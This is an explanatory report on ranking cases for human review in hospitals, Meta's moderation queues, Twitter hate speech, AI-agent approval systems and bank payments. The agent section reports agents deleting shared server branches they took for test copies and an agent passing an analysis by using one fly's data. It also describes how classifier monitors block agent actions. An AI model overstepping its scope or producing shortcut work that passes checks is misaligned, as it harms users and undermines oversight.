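### Watching the trend

One patient may be getting worse while another with a similar score is recovering. The first patient's score might rise from 0 to 2 to 4 in a day without reaching the threshold of 5, while the second's falls from 9 to 5. A rule based on the change in score would put the first patient ahead of the second.

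The number of alerts can also indicate how ill a patient is. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, a study of past hospital patients, more than ten alerts in a day occurred mainly among those who got worse and went to intensive care, and seldom among those who went home. A hospital could therefore combine ten alerts in a day into one urgent message to a doctor instead of sending ten routine ones, though by the tenth alert the patient may have been getting worse for hours.

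Detecting a trend requires frequent readings, and a patient who scores 0 may have only two a day. Small changes can also mislead. Under NEWS2, a pulse of 110 scores 1 point and a pulse of 111 scores 2, so a difference of one beat per minute can look like the start of a decline. Trends also give no warning of a sudden event such as a blood clot in the lung.

### Letting staff and families escalate

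NEWS2 allows staff to call for help at any score if they are worried about a patient. This covers some of what vital signs miss, since a nurse may notice that someone looks pale or has become unusually quiet. How well this works depends on the nurse's experience and on whether colleagues take the call seriously. CONCERN avoids relying on colleagues' response to a call by showing the nurse's worry to everyone. On an understaffed ward, however, a low CONCERN score could mean that the nurse had no time to check the patient.

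Relatives know how the patient normally behaves, which no score includes. Since 2024, hospitals in England have been introducing Martha's Rule, which lets patients and families request an urgent review by a different clinical team. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after her parents had repeatedly raised concerns. The rule helps least when patients are too ill to ask for a review and have no visitors, so hospitals still need staff to take readings at the bedside.

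## How do online platforms choose which posts people review?

Facebook once relied on its users to report posts they thought were inappropriate, and reviewers worked through the reports largely in the order they arrived. According to Meta, reviewers often spent too much time on mild or clearly harmless posts and too little on the ones that could do the most damage.

Meta has used software to rank posts for human review since at least August 2020, according to King and Gotimer's *How We Review Content*. The software ranks posts by severity, virality and how likely they are to break the rules, whether users or software flagged them. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) gives terrorism and suicide as examples of severe subjects, because posts about them can lead to offline harm. If the software is nearly certain that a post breaks the rules, it may remove the post without human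 review. Meta therefore uses uncertainty to decide which posts need a reviewer, and mostly uses stakes to decide which of those are reviewed first.

### Multiplying views by severity

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe how Meta turned these factors into a single number. At the end of 2021, around 15,000 reviewers were checking over 2 million pieces of content a day, or about 130 each. Meta had at first given each kind of violation a fixed share of the reviewers, which worked badly when one kind suddenly became more common. It then moved to a single model for every kind of violation, and Avadhanula and colleagues built a replacement for that model. Their system ranks posts by integrity value:

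integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Meta assigns a severity to each type of violation, and a post that breaks no rule has a severity of zero. The system predicts severity before anyone reviews the post. If a post has a 10% chance of being a violation with severity 50, its predicted severity should be about 5, so the prediction includes the likelihood of a violation. Posts that nobody reviews stay up, so this likelihood is also the probability that leaving the post up is an error. Integrity value is therefore close to an expected loss.

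The constant matters most for severe posts that few people will see. The table compares two invented posts.

| | Insulting joke | Threat of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted severity | 1 | 50 |
| Predicted future views | 50,000 | 200 |
| Integrity value without a constant | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrity value with a constant of 5,000 | 55,000 | 260,000 |

Without the constant, the reviewer sees the joke first, although the threat could end in an assault even if only its target reads it. A constant above about 820 puts the threat first. If the constant is too large, views barely affect the ranking. With a constant of 10 million, a post with a severity of 1.1 and no expected viewers would outrank one with a severity of 1 and 900,000 expected viewers. Avadhanula and colleagues say that Meta tuned the constant to give severe posts enough priority, but they publish neither its value nor the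 severity scores, so outsiders can't check how Meta weighs a threat against a joke.

The review queue favours posts whose integrity value is changing fastest, not simply those with the highest value, because reviewers can't prevent views that have already happened. A post that will get 50,000 views today can come before an equally severe one that will get 100,000 over a month.

### Learning severity from past reviews

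Meta has many risk models, each looking for a particular kind of violation. Some are machine-learning models, and others are simple rules that search for certain phrases. Their scores are not comparable, so the system rescales them by severity. Suppose a nudity model and a hate-speech model each give a post a score of 0.8. If reviewers have found that posts with this score have an average severity of 0.8 for the nudity model and 4 for the hate-speech model, the system multiplies the nudity score by 1 and the hate-speech score by 5. It learns a separate multiplier for each range of scores, and takes the highest result from any model as the post's predicted severity.

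The system updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight, because people who post banned material keep changing it to avoid detection. But it learns only from posts that people review. If the first few posts a new model flags happen to be harmless, the model's multiplier falls and the other posts it flags drop down the queue. Reviewers may then never see the later posts that would have shown the model to be useful.

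To avoid this, the system adds a margin for uncertainty to each severity estimate. A new model's post with an estimate of 2 and a margin of 3 counts as 5, so it is reviewed before an established model's post with an estimate of 4 and a margin of 0.2. The margin shrinks as reviews accumulate, roughly halving each time their number quadruples. Evaluating a new model this way uses up some reviews on harmless posts.

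Avadhanula and colleagues describe how, after the final of the 2021 European football championship, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless in most other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so Meta wrote a rule that flagged posts containing both the emojis and talk of football, and combined it with an estimate of the post's sentiment. The system uses the results of reviews to quickly estimate how useful such a rule is, and to give it less weight once the wave of abuse has passed.

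Lykouris and Weng argue that a margin of this kind can still produce too few reviews, because it raises a post's priority according to the harm that post might do and ignores what the software could learn from the review about similar posts. As with the bank's faulty update, reviewing one minor error could correct thousands of later decisions. They therefore add a second queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative. This queue holds only one post at a time, so it can't use up the reviewers' time.

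### The trial of August 2021

Meta compared the new system with the older ranker from 9 to 20 August 2021. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs chosen by the older ranker and 963,908 chosen by the new one. With the same reviewer capacity, the new system raised total integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%).

Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the older ranker would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to achieve the same value. That is roughly 400 full-time reviewers, or less than 3% of the 15,000 reviewers. This increase seems too small for a 13% gain, since extra reviews should be worth less than the average review. The estimate may cover only the part of the reviewers' work that the ranker controls.

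The gain is measured in integrity value, which depends on predicted views and on the severities Meta chose, so the trial shows that the new system was better at finding what Meta wanted to find. Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events, presumably the Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the system performs in a crisis, when the kinds of harmful post may change fastest.

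### Meta's new priorities in 2025

In January 2025, Meta narrowed the range of violations its software looks for. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), proactive enforcement now concentrates on illegal content and severe violations, and the company relies more on user reports for milder ones. This partly restores the old report-driven system. A mild violation could reach the top of the queue under the integrity-value formula if enough people were going to see it, but now it may not be reviewed until a user reports it.

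Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the share of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta didn't explain how it had calculated the drop in mistakes. If the figure counts mistakes, Meta could have halved it by removing half as many posts, without getting any better at choosing them. Spam removals did fall by half, from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledged that the company's efforts to reduce mistakes had increased violent and graphic content on Facebook, and said the company had taken steps to limit the increase.

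The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its hardest content decisions, criticised how the company made these changes. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board urged Meta to examine whether the changes would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries at war. A system that waits for people to report posts depends on their being able and willing to do so, which is probably least likely where the threats are worst.

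Much less seems to be public about how TikTok and YouTube order their review queues. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in 2024 as it moved towards AI moderation. Having fewer reviewers would make the order of the queue more important, but the job cuts don't show how TikTok chooses which cases people still review.

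### A second look before removal

Integrity value counts the harm of leaving a bad post up. Meta has a separate system, cross-check, for the opposite error of removing a post that breaks no rule. Under cross-check, which dates from 2013, certain posts that software or a reviewer marks for removal stay up until someone has checked the decision.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes two routes into this second review. In the first, a ranker can select anyone's post. It considers the probability that the removal is a mistake, along with four rough measures of the stakes: the post's predicted reach, the severity of the penalty, the sensitivity of the topic, and that of the account.

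The second route guarantees extra review for posts from accounts on Meta's lists, whatever the post is about. In October 2021 the lists contained about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages. They included politicians, human rights defenders, prominent publishers and advertisers who spent a lot of money.

Predicted reach is a poor reason to delay removing a post because wide reach makes both wrongly removing it and wrongly leaving it up more harmful. If a singer with 50 million followers posts something harmless, removing it deprives many people of it. If the post is abusive, the same followers see the abuse while it waits for its second review. Reach is therefore a good reason to review a post quickly, but whether the post should stay up in the meantime depends on how likely it is to break the rules and how severe the violation would be.

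The list-based route also favours leaving posts up. A regional team reviews a post first, and a more specialised team must agree before Meta removes it. Difficult cases can go on to a wider group of Meta's staff and finally to the company's leaders. If any reviewer finds no violation, the process stops and the post stays up. Each additional review therefore protects harmless posts but also makes harmful ones more likely to stay up. If each review has an independent 10% chance of missing a violation, a post that breaks the rules has a 19% chance of staying up after two reviews and a 34% chance after four.

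### What the Oversight Board found in 2022

Meta asked the Oversight Board to examine cross-check after the Wall Street Journal described it in 2021 as a way to exempt powerful users from the rules. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) accepts that Meta needs some protection against mistakes. Meta was then trying to enforce its rules on about 100 million pieces of content a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million errors a day. Meta said cross-check handled several thousand reviews a day, which could correct less than 1% of those errors even if every review found one.

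The Board objected to how Meta distributed this scarce protection. Some of Meta's rules and exceptions depend on context, and only specialised staff may apply them. About 0.01% of the content marked for enforcement reached those staff through cross-check. Posts from listed accounts always reached them before Meta could remove the posts, but ordinary users' posts rarely did.

Meta also gave a lot of weight to its own losses when it measured stakes. It judged an account's sensitivity partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, and the highest tag meant that a complaint could reach the chief executive. This measure favours celebrities and large advertisers over an activist no executive has heard of, even if the activist loses more when a post is removed. The Board found that Meta had no comprehensive way of identifying journalists and human rights defenders who should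 be on the lists.

Meta aimed to complete the regional team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but final decisions for listed accounts took more than five days on average.

| Posts from listed accounts | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Average, all countries | More than 5 days |
| Average, United States | About 12 days |
| Average, Afghanistan and Syria | About 17 days |
| Longest wait in the data Meta provided | 222 days |

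The posts stayed fully visible while they waited for review, and Meta told the Board that most views come while a post is fresh. By the time reviewers confirmed a violation, most of the harm they could have prevented had often already happened. Meta said the posts that waited longest were low in severity. But a video on the footballer Neymar's account, which had more than 100 million followers, once showed intimate images of another person without that person's consent. According to the Guardian, the video stayed up for more than a day, and an internal review found that people had viewed it 56 million times. Meta blamed a backlog, but any ranking by severity and reach should have put that post at the top.

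Regional teams reviewed ordinary users' posts only when they had time left after reviewing those from listed accounts. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta applied the original removal or warning. When reviewers examined posts chosen by the ranker, they found no violation in 70% to 80% of them, compared with 30% to 90% for listed accounts. Where the figure for listed accounts was 30%, a reviewer who took a ranked post instead would have been more than twice as likely to correct a mistake. Reviewing listed accounts first makes sense only if a mistake on a listed account does much more harm. The Board noted that Meta had provided no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check's decisions were more accurate than its normal ones.

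### Meta's response

Meta accepted 11 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, took no further action on five, and was still assessing one, according to a March 2023 update in Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021).

To reduce delays, Meta promised to clear the backlog for listed accounts and set time limits for decisions. It also considered letting the original decision take effect after a time, as it already did for ordinary users. It agreed that severe content should not remain visible during review and said it already removed some of the worst posts immediately. A temporary removal is reversible, like the freeze on the shopkeeper's account. Meta can restore a post that turns out to be harmless, although by then people may no longer want to read it.

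Meta refused to mark protected accounts publicly or to tell users when a post they report will get special treatment. It argued that this would make the accounts targets and help bad actors exploit the system. Secrecy may protect a dissident, but it also keeps users from seeing which companies and politicians benefit.

The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared its backlogs for listed accounts and cut a separate list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half. In March 2025, Meta asked the Board how it could extend cross-check to more users. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025), the resulting changes included investing more in a system called Dynamic Multi Review, while specialists kept the most sensitive posts, such as those about activism and journalism. Dynamic Multi Review sends a post to several reviewers and takes a majority vote. It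 can require more votes when the stakes are higher because a post has more views or could do more harm, regardless of who wrote it.

### Counting hateful posts or counting attention

A platform can measure its success by the share of harmful posts it reviews or by how much of people's exposure to those posts it prevents. Tonneau and colleagues compared the two measures for hate speech on Twitter, now X. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company.

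Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including those their authors had deleted. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to be gone than nonviolent ones, and widely noticed hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to be gone than obscure ones. Hateful tweets are rare, so the study could detect only large differences, but it found no sign that Twitter was removing the most harmful ones first.

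Software could not moderate the tweets alone, because no model Tonneau and colleagues tested could find most of the hateful ones without also flagging many that were merely rude. But the models ranked tweets fairly well, and about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers therefore simulated a queue in which people review the highest-ranked tweets. Three people check each tweet, and each person checks 100 tweets an hour, so the queue finishes about 267 tweets a day for each moderator working eight hours.

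One estimate is based on staffing figures that X published in 2023, which covered six of the eight languages studied, and assumes that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. With that staffing, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement (likes, replies and shares) with hateful tweets. Most of the benefit was in English, French and German, with almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The share of hateful tweets reviewed ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German.

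The next table shows what it would take to reach 80% on each measure, with costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue or in dollars.

| Target | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, all eight languages | Cost, English only | Cost, German only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 21,665 | 7.9% of revenue | 1.3% of revenue | $20.7 million |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% of revenue | 8.2% of revenue | $13.6 million |

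Preventing engagement with hateful tweets costs about half as much overall as reviewing 80% of them, because engagement is concentrated. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% got 80% of it. For German tweets, reviewing 80% of the hateful ones was cheaper, but that may be chance, because preventing engagement with them could plausibly cost anywhere from $8 million to $30 million.

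These cost estimates could be too high, because many platforms use one reviewer instead of three for most decisions, which would cut the costs to a third. They could also be too low, because the simulation ranks tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented by review. A real platform can't prevent engagement it has already observed, so it would have to rely on imperfect forecasts. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review.

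The ranking formula multiplies a tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its engagement. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the queue, but it is zero for a tweet with no engagement. A death threat that nobody has yet liked or answered therefore ranks at the bottom, tied with harmless tweets that have no engagement. A constant like Meta's would move the threat up the queue, but some more widely seen tweets would then go unreviewed.

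## When should an AI agent stop and ask for approval?

Payments, patients and posts mostly reach a reviewer as separate cases, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on each other to finish one task. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tidy a folder of client files and send each client a summary. The agent reads the files, edits some, deletes duplicates and emails the summaries.

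Small risks add up over many steps. If the agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. But if the agent asked for approval 200 times, the manager would save little or no effort by having it tidy the folder.

The harm may also come from a sequence of actions. The agent might open a file of staff salaries, copy a table from it into a summary, and email the summary to a client. Reading the file changes nothing, and the manager could remove the table from the summary. The email looks routine from its recipient and subject line alone. Huang and Zhou (2026) warn in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that approval checks can miss actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. A useful check on the email would have to cover what the agent had read earlier.

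A third difficulty is that the agent often judges the consequences of its own actions. If it mistakes a contract for a duplicate, it will also conclude that deleting it is harmless, so it has no reason to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that treated a shared resource as a test copy. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

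### Sorting actions by what they could destroy

Designers can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by attaching the stakes to types of action. Huang and Zhou describe an approval gate with three steps. It first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends whatever is left to a person. The sorting depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The office agent's actions might be sorted like this:

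| Action | Can the manager undo it? | Possible damage | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a client file | Nothing to undo | Small while the contents stay in the company | Allow |
| Edit a file that has saved versions | Yes | Small | Allow and check later |
| Delete a file that has a backup | Yes | A few minutes' work | Allow |
| Delete the only copy of a file | No | Possibly large | Ask |
| Email a summary to a client | No | Possibly large | Ask |
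| Send client files to an unknown address | No | Possibly very large | Block |

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can edit files inside a project without asking, because the developer can review the changes in the project's version history.

The table treats deletions differently depending on whether a backup exists, so the system has to check for one. Ordinary software can do this more reliably than the agent can guess. Similarly, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code looks up which changes the user hasn't saved and includes the result when a second model reviews the command.

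For purchases, the manager can let the agent spend up to a set limit without asking, such as 50 euros at a time and 200 euros a day. As with bank payments, the daily limit stops the agent from splitting a large sum into small ones. Huang and Zhou's nested limits include budget caps and restrictions on which files and networks an agent can reach. Such limits cap the loss even if nobody is watching. But a spending limit wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the salary table, because sending an email is free.

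An agent can use the expected-loss rule to decide when a prompt is worth the interruption. If the manager's time costs 30 euros an hour, a thirty-second prompt costs 25 cents. Before deleting a file that would cost 1,000 euros to recreate, the agent should ask for approval when the chance that the deletion is wrong exceeds 0.025%. This assumes the manager would notice the mistake.

### What current agents ask about

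According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code normally starts in "auto mode" in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's browsing agent, Claude in Chrome, also has an automatic mode. The table combines that documentation with Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August 2026.

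| | Claude Code in auto mode | Claude in Chrome in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Reading and editing most files in the working folder; installing software the project already lists | Most actions on websites, after an automatic safety check |
| Prompts the user | The first read outside the working folder; anything on the user's own "ask" list | Changing permission settings; granting authorisations; entering potentially sensitive information |
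| Blocks | Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session; mass deletion in cloud storage; sending sensitive data outside; releasing software to customers | Purchases; financial trades; creating accounts; permanent deletions |

The browsing agent asks before spending any money and, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, before opening financial sites. Sending a message isn't on the list of actions that always need permission, but the guide advises users to supervise the agent closely when it sends messages on their behalf.

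The blocks in Claude Code are less absolute, though some remain even with the user's explicit approval. To approve a blocked action in conversation, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so a vague "clean up old branches" wouldn't be enough. The approval normally covers only that action.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually either finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for approval. Finding a safer way isn't escalation, because one automated system has overruled another. After three blocks in a row or twenty in the session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

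OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the computer. According to OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026, its reasons to ask for approval include leaving the sandbox, using the network and running commands outside a trusted set. Approval requests go to the user by default, but users can send eligible ones to a reviewer agent.

These triggers depend mostly on what an action does or where it takes effect, and hardly at all on how sure the agent is. Auto mode even encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. This makes sense for tasks like renaming variables, but an agent that misunderstands its task can do a lot of permitted work that the user didn't want.

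Developers have been moving away from having agents ask about each action. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for individual and team subscribers. By November it was also the starting mode for Claude Code on every type of plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, are one exception. Their sessions start in manual mode, where Claude asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

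### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. Users may approve this often without being careless, because an attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine.

To test whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

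Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that people are more likely to miss rare targets.

The study probably understates somewhat how many dangerous commands people catch, because the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't harm them. But even if real users caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked.

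Low vigilance makes prompts much less valuable. If the office manager caught 13.6% of mistaken deletions, a prompt about the 1,000-euro file would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake exceeded about 0.18%, seven times the earlier figure. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous action, she would answer about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous action she caught, which would take about ten hours at five seconds a prompt.

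Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, which would exaggerate the difference.

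Users pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual actions. Users often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach, but the higher rate suggests that they read plans before answering.

An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would also send far fewer prompts. By Anthropic's earlier estimate, 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface are irreversible. At that rate, the office agent would ask once or twice in 200 actions, and the manager would have more reason to read each prompt.

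### Can a model decide for itself when to ask?

Another option is to let the agent decide which actions to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of real human decisions to test how eight language models make that choice. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

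In the test, the model first received a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. It then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Most conditions used 250 cases.

All the models escalated less when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but they differed greatly in how much accuracy they required. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. Each threshold implies a cost for an error under the earlier rule that a system should escalate when confidence is below 1 − *c/L*. The last column shows this cost as a multiple of the cost of a review.

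| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even for predictions that are certain to be right. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same developer, but one treats an error as five times as serious as the other does. A company that switched models to save money could change its escalation policy without noticing. Neither size nor design predicted the threshold, so the company would have to test each new model.

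Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of the 304 combinations. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while they were right 75% to 80% of the time. An overconfident model could still escalate often. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate, 97%, but escalated most cases because its threshold was even higher. The high threshold partly offsets the overconfidence, so correcting only the overconfidence would make the model escalate even more.

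DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so the models should escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. They also tested the models with more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
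| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The smaller Qwen model improved only with both changes. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, and the two effects roughly offset each other. Even in the best case, GPT-5-mini made the worse choice about one time in eight.

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With a hint of 91%, a ratio of 4 gives 0.36, so the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it should escalate. The trained model was right 98.3% of the time on one combination of task and wording and 100% of the time on all the others, including those with the film task, which it hadn't seen in training.

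This success depends on the hint. Without it, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a ratio of 50, it still made the right choice about 84% of the time, because it should escalate anything below 98% and a rough guess is good enough for that. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

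The office agent has no such hint. Nobody can tell it that 91% of deletions like this one are correct unless the company has kept records of past deletions and their outcomes. It would also need a cost ratio for each file, whereas the prompt supplied the ratio in the experiment. With both numbers, a few lines of code could apply the rule without a language model. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow the rule, but not where the numbers would come from.

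### Limiting how often an agent fails to ask

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, ask whether help would change the result. In their example, an agent confidently judges an Alzheimer's patient to be healthy, when a clinician could have supplied tests that revealed the disease. They call this a missed-support error. The missed-support rate is how often the agent acts alone when support would have materially improved its output.

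Suppose the office agent handles 1,000 files, and the manager's advice would improve the result for 100 of them. If the company allows a missed-support rate of 10%, the agent may act alone on at most ten of those 100. Within that limit, it should ask as rarely as possible. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that support would help exceeds a threshold. An agent that is very unsure about a file shouldn't ask if the manager would be just as unsure.

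The agent finds out whether help was useful only when it asks, so Kiyani and colleagues have it also ask about a small random share of the cases below the threshold. If one of those random questions helps, the threshold falls and the agent asks more often. If a question about a case above the threshold helps, the threshold rises slightly.

With a 10% limit and random questions in 5% of the low-scoring cases, a helpful random question lowers the threshold 170 times as far as a helpful question above the threshold raises it. The decrease is so large partly because each random question represents twenty similar cases, nineteen of which the agent handled alone. The increases and decreases balance when the missed-support rate is 10%. The method doesn't assume that future cases resemble past ones, so it suits an agent whose tasks keep changing.

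The researchers tested the method on medical questions, database queries, household planning and mathematics. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent asked for support much less often using the method than when the model itself decided when to ask, and its missed-support rate was similar or lower. In some of these tasks the support came from a tool such as a database, so the results are only limited evidence about busy people answering prompts.

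The basic version doesn't account for the size of the harm. It counts only whether support helps, so a misnamed file counts as much as a lost contract, and the ten permitted misses could be the ten most serious cases. Kiyani and colleagues mention that the measure could instead reflect how much support helps. A company could also set a separate, much lower limit for irreversible actions, but it would need many such cases to estimate the rate and might find it simpler to require approval for every irreversible action.

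### Who is responsible for an approved action?

Permission prompts can also shift blame onto users. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that developers treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise an agent. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. Suppose the office agent asks for permission to delete 43 files, and the manager can't tell whether they are duplicates without opening them all. If she clicks "allow" and a contract disappears, the records will show that she approved the deletion.

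According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight requires that users know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, can direct it, and can intervene in time. They argue that developers concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. They cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

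In a test at a biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used data from a single fly to represent the whole group, and by chance the result was close enough to pass. A person who approved the output by looking at the numbers would have missed the error, and asking for approval before each step might not have revealed it either.

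The best reply is that users know things nobody else does. The manager may be the only person who knows that an old contract still matters or that a client is about to sue. If the agent never asked, it would have to guess what she wants, and no developer could make that guess reliable. The rejected plans also suggest that people do exercise judgement when a question is about their goals. On this view, the problem is that agents ask too often and explain too little. If the prompt said that 41 of the 43 files had identical copies and named the two that didn't, the manager could make a real decision in a few seconds.

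Passi and Singh would accept much of this. They think users are necessary to oversight, and they want deliberate pauses at points where a person can still change the outcome. The reply is weaker on responsibility. Auto mode moves much of the checking from the user to Anthropic's classifier, but the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its browser guide says that no mode replaces the user's judgement. Yet people approved six out of seven clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so a click is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the action.

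Passi and Singh want organisations that use agents to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and to secure access to the records of any failure. Those records should include what each approval prompt displayed, so that after a loss the organisation can check whether the person who approved the action could have known it was wrong.

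## How can stakes and model uncertainty be combined in practice?

A bank that knows the amount and the error probability of each payment still needs a rule its software can apply. It could rank payments by expected loss and review from the top until reviewers run out of time. It could escalate any payment whose amount or error probability exceeds a set limit. It could sort payments into tiers by amount and require more confidence in each higher tier. It could also add a mandatory-review floor, an amount above which a person checks every payment regardless of the model's confidence.

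### Four rules applied to six payments

Suppose the analysts have time for three reviews. The either-signal rule escalates payments with an error probability of at least 10% or an amount of at least 10,000 euros. The tiered rule escalates payments under 1,000 euros if their error probability is above 20%, payments from 1,000 to 10,000 euros if it is above 2%, and larger payments if it is above 0.5%. The floor rule escalates every payment of at least 500,000 euros, and the remaining reviews go to the payments with the highest expected loss.

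| Payment | Amount (euros) | Error probability | Expected loss (euros) | Ranked by expected loss | Either signal | Tiered thresholds | Expected loss with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40% | 20 | – | Review | Review | – |
| B | 900 | 15% | 135 | Review | Review | – | – |
| C | 4,000 | 4% | 160 | Review | – | Review | Review |
| D | 15,000 | 0.4% | 60 | – | Review | – | – |
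| E | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| F | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | – | Review | – | Review |

Payment E is the only one that every rule sends to review. With perfect reviewers, ranking by expected loss prevents the loss of 895 of the 1,075 euros at risk. The either-signal rule saves slightly more, 915 euros, but needs five reviews, and five reviews chosen by expected loss would save 1,055. The either-signal rule misses payment C, which is fairly large and fairly doubtful but not extreme on either signal.

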